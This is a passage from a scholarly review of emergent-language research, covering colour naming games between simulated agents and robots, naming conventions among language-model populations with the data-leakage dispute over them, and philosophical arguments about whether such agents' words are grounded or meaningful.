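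Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents compared low-level properties of the two images. When they swapped the target and the other image, the most likely symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of noise pairs. That alone is weak evidence, because with 100 equally common names the symbol would also change about 99 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger because they saw the same patterns with other vocabularies, including one of only two symbols. With two such names, the symbol would change in only about half of all pairs, whereas it would always change if the symbols meant "the brighter one" and "the darker one". Lazaridou and Baroni note that comparing average brightness in patches of the images might require only two symbols.

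A comparison like this would be even more effective in a colour game. If three objects were shown and no two were equally light, the words "lightest", "middle" and "darkest" would always identify the right one. Agents could therefore score 100 per cent on thousands of colours without having any colour categories. A neural network might develop such a code, but the scripted agents cannot, because their words can refer only to regions of colour space.

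An experimenter can test for a relative code by showing the same green object first with two lighter objects and then with two darker ones. A speaker using a relative code has to change words, while a speaker using colour categories usually doesn't need to. However, a speaker with several suitable words may reasonably prefer a more precise one when the other objects are similar.

Testing on unseen objects rules out the possibility that agents have memorised a word for each training object. But the results with noise show that a code can work on new objects because it does not depend on what they are. For colour agents, the most revealing new objects are intermediate shades, because agents with different category borders will name them differently.

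### Partners who have not met

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) show that two agents can succeed every time while using their words in opposite ways. In their game, the sender sees a red or green light and sends a word, and the receiver then opens or closes a switch. Both learn whether the action was right, but the sender doesn't see the action and the receiver doesn't see the light. The agents take turns in each role.

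Suppose that red requires an open switch and green a closed one. The following pair never fails:

| | Word for red | Word for green | Action on hearing "tibu" | Action on hearing "mako" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | "tibu" | "mako" | Closes | Opens |
| Agent B | "mako" | "tibu" | Opens | Closes |

When A sees red and says "tibu", B correctly opens the switch. But if A heard its own word, it would close the switch. All 1,000 runs with two agents ended with practically perfect rewards. In about 40 per cent of them, the agents ended up using the words in the same way, and in another 40 per cent they used them in opposite ways.

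Adding a third agent shows whether the original pair used the words in the same way. If A says "tibu" when the light is red and B says it when the light is green, the newcomer can't learn one correct response. After 10,000 more games, the enlarged groups averaged only 80 per cent of the maximum reward. The runs in which the original pair had used the words in the same way recovered fully.

Groups of three that mixed freely from the beginning almost always avoided the problem, because their games could all succeed only if each agent spoke and listened in the same way. A's way of speaking must fit B's way of listening, which must fit C's way of speaking, which must fit A's way of listening. If two of the three agents never play each other, this requirement no longer holds, and Kondylidis and colleagues found that opposite uses returned.

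In the colour naming game, pointing prevents this misunderstanding because both agents see which object the speaker meant. Each agent also uses the same links between words and categories for speaking and listening. Neural agents with separate knowledge for the two roles can develop a different code for each. Lazaridou and Baroni describe two experiments in which this happened, and a third in which adding another agent was enough to produce a common code. They consider it a serious flaw that most simulations test agents only with their training partners.

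To test whether a population shares a code, an experimenter can keep some pairs of agents apart during training and then measure how well they understand each other at their first meeting. In a group of ten, for example, five of the 45 possible pairs could be withheld. Success within these pairs would show that the code does not depend on two particular agents having adjusted to each other. Agents from separately trained populations are unsuitable for this test because each population invents its own words.

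Adding one agent to the population, as Kondylidis and colleagues did, tests whether a newcomer can learn the code while its inventors are still present. If agents are replaced one by one until none of the originals is left, and communication still succeeds, as in the slower replacements of Steels and Belpaeme, this shows that the population can pass on a working code. It doesn't show that the code stayed the same, since the words could have changed along the way. Testing that requires comparing the vocabularies at the beginning and the end.

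### One run or many

The curve published by Nevens and colleagues comes from a single run, which is enough to demonstrate the software but not to show how reliable the result is. Even a final score of 100 per cent means only that the last 50 games all succeeded, and a population with a true success rate of 94 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving that. If the score covered the last 250 games instead, a population with a true rate of 98.8 per cent would have about the same chance of a perfect score.

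The same game can succeed with some random starting values, or seeds, and fail with others. Bouchacourt and Baroni ran each version of their game with 100 seeds. When the agents saw the same photographs, 96 runs succeeded, but only 19 did when the agents saw different ones. The percentages in the paper's table come from the best seed in each version, so they show what the agents can achieve rather than how they typically perform.

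Averages can mislead too. Kondylidis and colleagues checked how often the receiver did what the sender would have done on hearing the same word. In runs with two agents, most pairs understood each other either always or never, so the average of 49 per cent does not describe a typical pair.

Repeating training with different random seeds also shows whether the task determines the code. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, each of the ten runs ended with a different assignment of symbols to states. Colour agents trained with different seeds would likely develop different words, but similar categories if their world had six clearly separate colours.

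### Measures and standards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have proposed many measures besides success but have not agreed on a standard set. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications and found that the most common measures were tests on unseen inputs or with unseen partners, and topographic similarity. Topographic similarity is the correlation between how different two meanings are and how different their messages are. It suits messages made up of meaningful parts, such as "dark blue", but reveals little about single invented colour words, because similar colours need not have similarly spelled names.

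Other measures in the survey are better suited to a colour game. Inter-agent divergence compares how different agents respond to the same message, and within-agent divergence compares one agent's behaviour as sender and as receiver. Another measure is how quickly new listeners learn when trained on a finished language, often for a new task. Peters and colleagues warn that neither higher nor lower values of a measure are always better, so it remains unclear what makes an emergent language good.

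Recent studies usually report at least one measure of the code itself alongside communicative success. Two studies discussed earlier, one on wines and credit card transactions and one on conventions among neural networks, report how often agents would choose the same word. Kondylidis and colleagues compare how sender and receiver interpret a word. Omoto and Taniguchi train an image generator to reconstruct each photograph from the agents' message, then measure how similar the reconstruction is to the photograph. On one similarity scale, the agents' messages scored 0.247, compared with 0.022 for random messages, 0.031 for one message repeated for every image and 0.438 for human captions. The random and repeated messages are important because an image generator can produce a plausible picture from a message that contains no information. A simple equivalent for a single colour would be to predict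 the colour from the word and measure the error.

Statistical standards vary just as much. *Where Do You Mean?* (2026), which studies cooperating robots rather than invented words, has a demanding protocol. It requires at least 50 test seeds for each main condition, uses the same seeds across compared conditions, and reports confidence intervals and the size of each difference. The researchers choose all settings on separate development scenes and then keep them fixed. By comparison, the results on messages and partners' states come from ten seeds, and those on misunderstandings between pairs come from 1,000 runs.

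The tests that bear on each claim in a colour naming game are as follows:

| Claim | Tests | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents solve the task | Compare success with guessing in the same scenes; add objects or make their colours more similar; repeat with many seeds | Success is no better than guessing, or only a few seeds succeed |
| The words help | Train with scrambled words; change the word while the scene stays the same | Success does not fall, or the hearer points to the same object whatever the word |
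| The agents share a code | Compare the words that agents choose for the same topic; test each agent in both roles; test pairs that have never met; replace the population and compare vocabularies | Agents choose different words, new pairs fail, or newcomers cannot learn the code |
| Their categories match | Name intermediate shades; show the same topic among different objects; measure category variance or interpretation variance | Agents put borders in different places, or a word depends only on how the topic compares with the other objects |

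## What emerges and what the experimenter builds in

Suppose a population passes all these tests, so its agents really do share words and categories. It remains to ask where the code came from. The claim that it emerged relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The agents begin without words or categories.
2. No agent can read another's internal state, and nobody directs the population.
3. The agents end with a shared code that works.
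4. Nothing else supplied the code.

If all of this is true, the code must have come from the agents' interactions.

Nevens and colleagues' robots begin with empty lists of words and categories, but they have rules for making both. Toquebiau and colleagues' neural agents start with 100 ready-made symbols that have no meanings yet. Steels and Belpaeme rule out both "telepathy" and a central controller. The software pairs the agents at random, which favours no particular word. But every agent runs the same program, which raises a word's score after a success and lowers the scores of its competitors, so the agents don't have to develop a shared method for reaching agreement.

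Tests of success and shared use can establish that the code works. It is much harder to defend the claim that nothing else supplied it, because the agents receive at least six kinds of help:

| What the agents receive | Attempts to remove or weaken it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A colour space with ready-made distances | Bleys varied each agent's perception at random | Equal success, less similar categories |
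| Objects already separated from the background | Real robots each segmented the scene, using the same software | They often disagreed about where an object ended |
| A script with alternating roles | Toquebiau and colleagues gave each agent one fixed role | Games succeeded, but speakers kept different words |
| Partners that always cooperate | None in the colour games of Steels and Belpaeme, Bleys, or Nevens and colleagues | – |
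| Pointing that reveals the topic | Agents learned from many scenes without feedback | Slower learning, less similar categories |
| A few clearly different colours | Kågebäck and colleagues had listeners search a chart of 330 chips | Agents still developed efficient colour words |

Of the built-in components, the colour space probably contributes most, because it fixes in advance which colours resemble each other, and the agents only decide where to divide it. Steels and Belpaeme mention a simulation by Nicolas Neubauer that let part of the space develop. His agents came to treat brightness as a separate dimension with categories such as light and dark, which made expressions like "dark blue" possible.

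Segmentation has had less attention. One commentator, Wright, objected that people also have to negotiate what counts as a single object. Steels and Belpaeme agreed, and suggested that feedback from games could shape the boundaries of objects just as it shapes categories.

If a result changes when the same program runs again with different random numbers, the difference cannot come from the colour space or the script. By this standard, the words emerge completely. The categories emerge in part, since Steels and Belpaeme's separate populations divided the same colour space differently. The number of categories depends heavily on the objects and on the rule for when a speaker creates a new category. The experimenter builds in the abilities to form categories, take turns and follow a pointing gesture.

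### Learning without feedback

Pointing is the assumption for which critics have worked out an alternative. In *Learning colour words is slow*, Vogt and Smith describe cross-situational learning, a method of learning without feedback. Suppose a hearer meets the word "fusemo" in three scenes. The first contains green, red and yellow objects, the second green, blue and red, and the third green, purple and yellow. After the first scene, the word could mean any of three colours. After the third, the hearer favours green without anyone having pointed to it, because only green was present every time.

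Vogt and Coumans (2003) found that agents playing the guessing game learned much faster than agents without feedback and chose the same words much more often. Cross-situational learning improves when the agents' categories are already similar, when learners assume that different words have different meanings, and when each scene contains few objects. Without pointing, the results therefore depend more on other assumptions.

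Vogt and Smith count the slowness in favour of their model. They cite an estimate that children need more than 1,000 trials to learn "red", "green" and "yellow", and a widespread view that children receive little correction when learning words. But the same research suggests that children must first discover that these words refer to colour. Agents in the colour game don't have this problem because they perceive only colour. So children may be slow for reasons unrelated to feedback.

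Steels and Belpaeme answer that their agents never correct each other's words. The agents find out only whether communication worked, as people usually do. For example, a mother who asks her child for a cookie and gets a doll will try again. Steels and Belpaeme also doubt that such slow learning could get started among real robots, where noise and errors keep interfering.

The cookie example is partly convincing, but the simulated feedback is far more reliable than a mother's because it follows every failed game and always identifies the topic. An experiment in which the speaker pointed after only some failures, or sometimes pointed to the wrong object, would show how much of this reliability the agents need.

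### Agents that choose their own tasks

Experimenters also decide what the agents practise and when. According to *How Intrinsic Motivation can Speed Up Language Emergence* (2015), researchers typically plan the stages of learning carefully, but agents could set their own challenges instead. Cornudella, Poibeau and van Trijp (2016) tried this with colour in *The Role of Intrinsic Motivation in Artificial Language Emergence*. They drew on the psychologist Mihaly Csíkszentmihályi's theory of flow, which holds that people become absorbed in an activity when its difficulty matches their skill, bored when it is too easy, and anxious when it is too hard.

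The agents had three tasks of increasing difficulty:

- name one of three typical colours with a single word, such as "green";
- describe one of five colours by adding a degree, as in "greenish";
- describe one of six mixed colours with two colour words and a degree, as in "blueish purple".

Each agent kept a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each task. A score of 1 counted as boredom and sent the agent to a harder task, while a score stuck at 0 counted as anxiety and sent it to an easier one. A success added 0.005. A failure subtracted 0.02, reduced by up to 0.015 for the agent's own competence. Without any reduction, four successes make up for one failure, so confidence grows only if the agent succeeds in more than 80 per cent of its games. With the full reduction, confidence grows if the agent succeeds in more than 50 per cent.

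In populations of ten, agents began moving to the second task after about 2,000 games, and some reached the third after about 5,000. By 30,000 games, all agents had full confidence in all three tasks, and more than 90 per cent of games succeeded.

The experimenters no longer decided when the agents moved to the next task, but they still chose the three tasks and their order, gave the agents the operations for grading and combining colours, and built the simplest scenes from the focal colours of English. The speaker still pointed to the topic after a failure. Cornudella and colleagues report no comparison group with a fixed timetable, so their results show that agents can pace themselves, but not whether this helps.

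### What a model may take for granted

It is normal in science to assume some abilities to explain others. Steels and Belpaeme compare their models to game theory in economics, which works out what follows if people interact in certain ways, often without data on whether they do. When the commentator Jan Pieter Maes objected to the guessing game, they conceded that they take shared attention for granted. Building robots that can guess each other's intentions is an enormous problem in itself, and they wanted to study what happens once agents can attend to the same thing. They also kept the colour space fixed so that any difference between populations with and without words would be due to the games.

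This defence supports the claim that if agents can see colours, follow a pointing gesture and cooperate, then playing the game is enough to give them shared colour words. Robots built with these abilities meet that condition.

But the defence works only if the assumptions leave the result open. A model may assume a colour space when explaining how the word "fusemo" spreads, because the space does not contain the word. If the experimenter shows agents six tight clusters of colour, however, the experiment does little to explain why they end up with six categories. The assumptions are hard even to identify when the agents are based on language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of human text, because nobody has a full list of what is already built into them.

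### A naming game between language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of the same language model. In each game, two agents each chose one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The letters did not refer to anything, so the agents had no colours to categorise and no topic to identify. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, the agent's score and its last five games. The prompt referred to "Player 1" and "Player 2" but did not mention a population.

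The researchers tested four models. With three of them, the population settled on a single letter within 15 rounds, or about 30 games per agent. The fourth and oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

These agents already have words when they begin, and their training may have given them more than words. When the researchers offered the whole alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly chose "A" in their first game, and the population converged on it. The agents mostly agreed before they had exchanged anything, so the main experiment left out "A".

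Even without a first-round favourite, some letters won far more often than others. With only Q and M available, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, which is statistically even. A preference for M appeared once they had a history of play. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the resulting tendency of whole populations to favour one letter a collective bias.

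They also added agents that always said the losing letter. These agents needed to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter.

### The data-leakage dispute

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The first was that the simulation code makes agents discard their other words after a match, as in the minimal naming game, so it is trivial that they reuse the matching word.

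In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended this rule as a standard part of the game. They added that agreement within pairs does not guarantee agreement across a population, because different pairs may settle on different words. A rule that treats all words alike also cannot explain why some win more often. The method they originally described also gives every agent the full list of letters in every game. If the program worked that way, discarding words cannot have limited what the models chose.

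The second objection was that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules, ten times each, and asked what the set-up reminded them of, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted convergence. Barrie and Törnberg argue that if the games were in the training data, conventions that appear spontaneous could reflect that data.

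Flint Ashery and colleagues gave several answers, of unequal strength:

- **The rules favour no letter.** A model that knows the game still doesn't know whether to choose Q or M. This is right about the rules, but training can supply a preference that the rules do not, as the case of "A" shows.
- **The models think they have one partner.** Asked whether they were facing a single player or a population, all the models they tested said a single player, every time. Knowledge of how populations converge is therefore unlikely to have guided their choices.
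- **The recommended strategy would prevent agreement.** If every agent kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would lock in different letters.
- **Committed minorities can overturn a convention.** This rules out agents that simply act out a known ending. It doesn't rule out agents that learned from their training data how to adapt to a partner.
- **Some populations switch letters by themselves.** Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned a weak convention although no minority opposed it, contrary to the advice to repeat what works. But this is also evidence of a strong preference within the model.

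After a single game between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 per cent of the time. If agents always followed this rule, one that said Q and one that said M would swap letters whenever they met, so a population with 14 agents saying Q and 10 saying M would keep those numbers for ever. To reach agreement, agents need something more, such as longer memories or occasional departures from the rule.

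Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from local interactions without a central authority, and agents with prior knowledge can meet that standard. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that economics students are more likely than others to reach the predicted outcome in coordination games. The experiment supports the claim that nobody directed the population to the letter it settled on, but it cannot show that the ability to form conventions arose during the game.

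### What the model brings and what the group adds

Later studies separate the two contributions more clearly. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history of games. They could then use these probabilities to simulate large populations without running the model each time.

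The winning word becomes more predictable as the population grows. Above a certain size, which varied from 2 to about 10,000 agents, every population that agreed chose the same word. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations based on the models Qwen and Phi favoured "her", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his", although single agents of all four had nearly the same initial tendencies. The winning word in a large population is therefore already determined, by the rerun test. It follows from the model's stored responses, and therefore from its training. The interaction is still necessary, because the winner can't be predicted from an agent's first choice.

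In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused the same probabilities but changed which agents could meet. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every type of network. The exceptions were two word pairs with GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, but "he" won every run when each agent had four fixed partners.

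The network could also determine whether a population agreed at all. With the words "young" and "old", Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed when any two agents could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed partners. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners before every game, the populations again failed to agree. The model's responses were identical in all these runs, so recall cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that interaction has an effect of its own.

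Memory also matters. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 simulations with 16 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, each connected to three others. They first checked 2,000 choices by agents without memory and found no significant preference among the ten letters. During the games, each agent saw its last two, five or ten games, and the procedure never made it discard a letter.

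In networks with short paths between agents, 99.6 per cent of the final games succeeded when agents remembered two games, but only 85.2 per cent when they remembered ten, apparently because old failures kept influencing them. More competing letters survived in networks with tight clusters, where agents often succeeded with their neighbours while the population as a whole remained divided. A model that simply reproduced the textbook outcome would not produce these divisions.

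The agents' individual choices are harder to interpret. The choices fitted a standard strategy called fictitious play, in which a player expects partners to do what they have done most often so far. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the same histories to two other models, they made the same choice about 95 per cent of the time. The models may have learned the strategy from similar texts, or it may be the obvious response to the prompt.

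De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, did build in the rule that Barrie and Törnberg criticised. The program plays the minimal naming game, except that a language model replaces the check of whether the listener knows the word. If the model answers yes, both agents discard all their other words. If π is the share of yes answers for words on the listener's list and φ is the share for words not on it, their theory predicts agreement between two competing words when

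3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

A perfect listener (π = 1, φ = 0) scores 2. A listener that answers by tossing a coin (both 0.5) scores −0.5. But a listener that never accepts an unknown word needs to recognise a known one only slightly more than a third of the time. In this design the built-in rule accounts for much of the result, and the objection about discarding words is a strong one.

### Separating convergence from recall

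Swapping the labels throughout an agent's history is more informative than asking the model whether it recognises the game. Asking is a weak test because a model may recognise the game without using that knowledge, or use it without being able to name the game. If the agent has no preference between the labels, its choices should swap too. Llama 3.1 failed this test with Q and M even though its first choices were evenly split, so checking only the first round is not enough.

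Another test is to stop information from passing between the agents, for instance by showing each one an invented history. Any agreement that remains must come from what the agents already share, as it largely did with the letter "A". Conversely, changing the network while keeping the model's responses fixed isolates what the interaction adds.

Experimenters can also ask for words that no training text contains. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026), agents invented names for computer-generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts, so they cannot have recalled the names they agreed on. Two agents with three pictures needed about 16 games to reach 95 per cent consensus, and 20 agents with ten pictures needed about 4,570.

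Prior knowledge could have shaped the agents' categories, because each agent saw the pictures through CLIP, a model already trained to link images with English text. CLIP matched the pictures with fitting English words, including "rock" and "creature", so it already had useful ways of telling them apart. Sendra-Arranz and colleagues nevertheless say that the unfamiliar pictures rule out any influence from prior knowledge. Both agents also saw the chosen picture before naming it, so the hearer never had to find it from the word.

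*Lexical Consensus* (2026) involves even less invention because its agents receive artificial labels from outside, so it is not presented as mainly a study of unconstrained language emergence.

Prompts can also build in part of the result. In Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), *From Signals to Structure*, two agents based on GPT-5.4 mini develop codes for eight objects that differ in colour, shape and size. With a private notebook and 25 possible messages, the receiver picked the right object out of four options 86.7 per cent of the time. But the sender's prompt includes instructions to reuse the same code for the same object and to give different objects different codes. The particular codes can still emerge, but the experimenters supplied the rule of using them consistently.

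Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have read about, but they consider this difficult and see no complete solution without strict control over the training data. One could train two otherwise identical models, leave everything about coordination games and conventions out of one model's data, and have populations of each play the same game. If both converged in the same way, knowledge of the research literature could not be the reason. But the model with the reduced data would still have learned from texts by people who follow conventions. Only agents without such training, like the colour naming robots, can show a vocabulary forming where there was none before.

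## Whether the agents' words mean anything

A new vocabulary can work well without it being clear that its words have meanings. "Fusemo" might mean something in at least three senses:

- It picks out objects. When one robot says "fusemo", the other reliably points to something green.
- It belongs to a category that the robot formed through its own sensors, such as the region around (7, 246, 9).
- The robot understands it, as a person understands "green".

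Communicative success is evidence of the first. To check the second, an experimenter has to look at the agent's stored categories and how it acquired them. Philosophers and robotics researchers argue mostly about what the second requires and whether it could ever amount to the third.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asks how the symbols in a machine could mean something to the machine, not just to the people who use it. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters that the learner can't read. A computer that handles symbols only by their shape is in the same position.

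Harnad builds on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines answering Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers could pass for a Chinese speaker's even though he understood nothing. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules would not understand Chinese either. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's argument also applies to neural networks, whereas Harnad's applies only to purely symbolic programs. Harnad also thinks his problem has a solution.

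His solution uses three kinds of representation. Iconic representations copy what the senses receive and let an agent judge how alike two things are. Categorical representations keep only the features that separate members of a category from everything else, and can have names attached to them. Symbolic representations combine these names. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "horse with stripes", so the word "zebra" inherits its connection to the world from "horse" and "stripes".

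Colour naming robots have something like Harnad's iconic and categorical representations in their camera readings and prototypes. But Harnad calls a set of category names an "inert taxonomy" as long as the names don't combine into statements. By his standard, a colour word such as "fusemo" is connected to the world but is not yet a symbol.

Harnad's behavioural test is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. Passing it would not guarantee that the system had subjective meaning, but he thinks that for a system with the full range of human abilities, passing is as close to a guarantee as anyone can get.

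### Steels's claim to have solved the problem

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, calls a symbol grounded if the agent has a method for deciding, from its sensor data, whether the symbol's concept fits an object. By that definition, the robot Shakey already had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. It could carry out a command to go to the next room and approach a big pyramid. But its programmers had worked out how it should recognise a pyramid and what counted as big.

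For Steels, the real question is therefore whether a robot can establish these connections by itself. He thinks training a robot on labelled examples doesn't settle this, because people choose the examples and supply the words. In the colour game, the agents produce both the categories and the words themselves. Steels treats their rising success as the objective test of his claim, since agents that failed to coordinate would do no better than chance.

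The program is better evidence for this claim than success in the game, because it contains no colour words or categories at the start. Success is a poor test because it shows that words pick out objects, but not where the connection came from. Steels's first requirement is also a physical body, but for the details of the colour game he refers readers to his simulations with Belpaeme, in which no agent had a camera. The later game with Nao robots fits his description better.

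Elsewhere in the chapter, Steels sets a higher standard. He requires an understanding, at least in principle, of how individuals choose which meanings are worth expressing, how different perspectives arise, and how meanings combine. A game with single colour words only partly meets the first requirement, because the script already limits the agents to talking about colour. Steels points to other robot experiments on perspective and grammar, so his claim rests more on a research programme than on the colour game.

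### A stricter condition

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), reject all eight solutions they review, including Harnad's. They require "zero semantical commitment", which means that an agent may start with sensors, algorithms and the ability to learn, but nobody may build meanings into it or supply them from outside.

Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the categories. Taddeo and Floridi object that a network trained on labelled examples gets its meanings from the trainer. A network trained without labels still needs built-in biases, and somebody has to check whether the groups it finds make sense.

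Taddeo and Floridi add in a second article, *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), that language games in Wittgenstein's sense clearly fail the condition, because the players already share a means of communication, negotiate what words mean and pursue purposes together. They are discussing Wittgenstein's theory, not Steels's robots, which begin without shared words. But part of the objection applies to the robots too. When a hearer doesn't know a word and the speaker points to an object, the program makes the hearer link the word to a category for that object, so no robot has to discover that sounds can be names.

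This rule determines how words work in general, but not what any particular word means. It is hard to tell whether the rule is a permitted ability or a forbidden meaning, because the condition doesn't clearly distinguish the two.

Taddeo and Floridi's own solution starts with actions. Whenever their imaginary robot turns left, for example, it enters a particular internal state. A second part of the robot monitors these states and attaches symbols to them, so the first meanings are the robot's internal states. At this stage the robot needs no partner or goal.

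Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that this solution fails its own condition. Without goals, the robot cannot use a symbol rightly or wrongly, so it means no more by the symbol than a sunflower means by turning towards the sun. If the robot does have goals, someone or something has given it a standard of success, which the condition forbids. This is a good objection, because a word can hardly have meaning if nobody could misuse it.

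Müller is also unconvinced by Steels, and asks for whom a successful game is a success. The agents change their scores after a failure, but the outcome has no other consequences for them. He adds that a robot may model the function of communication without having meanings, just as "a model of lactation does not produce milk". Steels thinks that people who make such comparisons look for the explanation in the wrong place. His example is money, which depends on agreements and institutions rather than on what coins are made of. European countries were able to replace their currencies with the euro overnight, and everything kept working.

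The answer depends on whether meaning is defined by its function, like money, or by its physical makeup, like milk. Müller separates two problems. The "easy" problem is to explain and reproduce the behaviour and function of meaning in artificial agents, and he lists Steels's work among the existing answers. The "hard" problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, including the experience of understanding. He thinks robot experiments don't address the hard problem and that only the easy one is urgent.

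*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) instead calls the symbol grounding problem ill-posed, because it inherits the assumption that a mind is a ready-made symbol system. In the colour game, for example, the agents never have a stock of meaningless symbols to connect to the world, because each invented word starts out attached to a category.

### Naming objects and teaching categories

In *Language and the game of life*, one of the commentaries on Steels and Belpaeme's colour simulations, Harnad (2005) says he thinks the simulations contain the right components in the wrong arrangement. He argues that language did not evolve for telling a partner which of several visible objects one has in mind, because pointing would have been enough.

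Animals need to know what to do with different kinds of things, such as which mushrooms to eat. They learn this from the consequences of their mistakes. Language can spare them some of those mistakes, because one individual can describe a category to another that has never met an example. Names can only do this when they are combined into descriptions.

Harnad also considers colour a poor example of a category because it has few dimensions, people's senses largely prepare them to categorise it, and a colour word is hard to replace with a description, whereas there are many ways to describe a chair.

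He also says that categorising objects is different from telling them apart. An agent can pick the greenest of three objects by comparing them, but to categorise an object it has to judge it without comparing it to other objects. Colour naming agents can do this to some extent, since they can find the nearest prototype for a single object. But hearers always choose the best match, so they cannot judge that no object fits.

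Steels and Belpaeme reply that they wanted to know how far categories that come from perception can become coordinated, not to explain how language evolved or how people learn categories from definitions. They regard drawing attention to something as a basic function of language, already present in animal alarm calls. Words have advantages over pointing, because gestures are easy to misread and words can work when two individuals don't see the same scene. They also deny that categorisation is ever absolute, since context determines which distinctions are useful.

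Their example of a human guessing game is a mushroom hunter who warns a companion not to eat the yellow ones. This supports Harnad more than them. The warning takes several words and teaches the companion something about yellow mushrooms that will still be useful tomorrow, whereas a colour naming agent that hears "fusemo" learns only which object its partner means now.

### Two robots with swapped colours

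Boris Kotchoubey, another commentator, accepted that the simulations had made progress towards robots that can communicate. But he thought they explained only why individuals use similar words in similar ways, not how those words could stand for similar experiences. He also warned that agents might develop human-like categories through processes quite unlike those in the brain, and so seem more relevant to psychology than they are.

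A fault in one of the Nao robots would illustrate his first point. Suppose that the hearer's camera software swaps the red and green values. In the first "fusemo" game, the speaker still records the green monster as (7, 246, 9), but the hearer now records it as (243, 5, 2), which the speaker would call red. The two prototypes for "fusemo" are

√[(7 − 243)² + (246 − 5)² + (9 − 2)²] ≈ 337

apart, compared with 7.9 when both cameras work normally.

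The robots would play just as well as before. The swap changes all the hearer's readings in the same way, so the distance between any two of them stays the same. The green monster is still close to the hearer's prototype for "fusemo", and a red monster is still far away. The hearer therefore makes the same choices as a robot without the fault, and no number of successful games would reveal the swap.

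The robots mean the same thing by "fusemo" if its meaning is the set of objects it applies to, but opposite things if its meaning is the value they store. Kotchoubey's question is about experience, and neither the games nor the stored numbers show whether the robots have any.

He suggests that tasks other than naming can bring researchers closer to what people experience. In a 1984 experiment, Kay and Kempton showed people two greens and a blue, with one of the greens closer to the blue than to the other green. When asked which colour looked least like the others, people chose the blue. When they compared the colours two at a time, they judged the two greens to be further apart than the closer green and the blue. The effect of the colour names on people's judgements apparently depended on the question.

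Similar tests would not expose the faulty robot, because its judgements of similarity would also be normal. They could expose it if the software converted the swapped values to L\*a\*b\*. Pure green is much lighter than pure red in that colour space, so the swap would change some of the distances between colours, and the robot would judge the wrong pairs to be alike.

Steels and Belpaeme replied to Kotchoubey that agents can talk about colours only if they have first divided them into categories. They mentioned experiments by Joachim De Beule in which agents divided time into categories such as past, present and future. This shows that word use depends on categories inside each agent, but not that the categories are alike, let alone that the agents have similar experiences. Swapped experiences would be harmless, though, for robots that only need to hand each other the right brick.

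### Bright or yellow

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "animal", "running" or "part of a rabbit". Pointing at the rabbit doesn't show which meaning is right, because the same gesture could indicate any of them.

The same can happen with colour. Suppose that agent A uses "pelora" for yellow, with a prototype at (90, 0, 80) in L\*a\*b\*. Agent B has learned the word from scenes in which the yellow object was also the brightest, and has stored only a lightness of 90. They succeed every time until a bright blue object appears beside a slightly darker yellow one, which is the topic:

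| Object | Colour value | Distance from A's prototype | Difference from B's lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (topic) | (82, 0, 75) | 9.4 | 8 |
| Bright blue | (90, −10, −12) | 92.5 | 0 |
| Red | (50, 70, 45) | 87.9 | 40 |

When agent A says "pelora" and agent B points to the blue object, the two may still mean different things by the word. Loetzsch's robots had this problem when one used "renefi" for wide objects and another used it for reddish ones.

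The bright blue object rules out one misunderstanding, but others, such as "yellow or purple", remain possible until a purple object appears. Harnad makes the general point in his commentary that examples never completely determine a category. Someone may have named everything correctly so far and still encounter something later that shows the category was only approximate.

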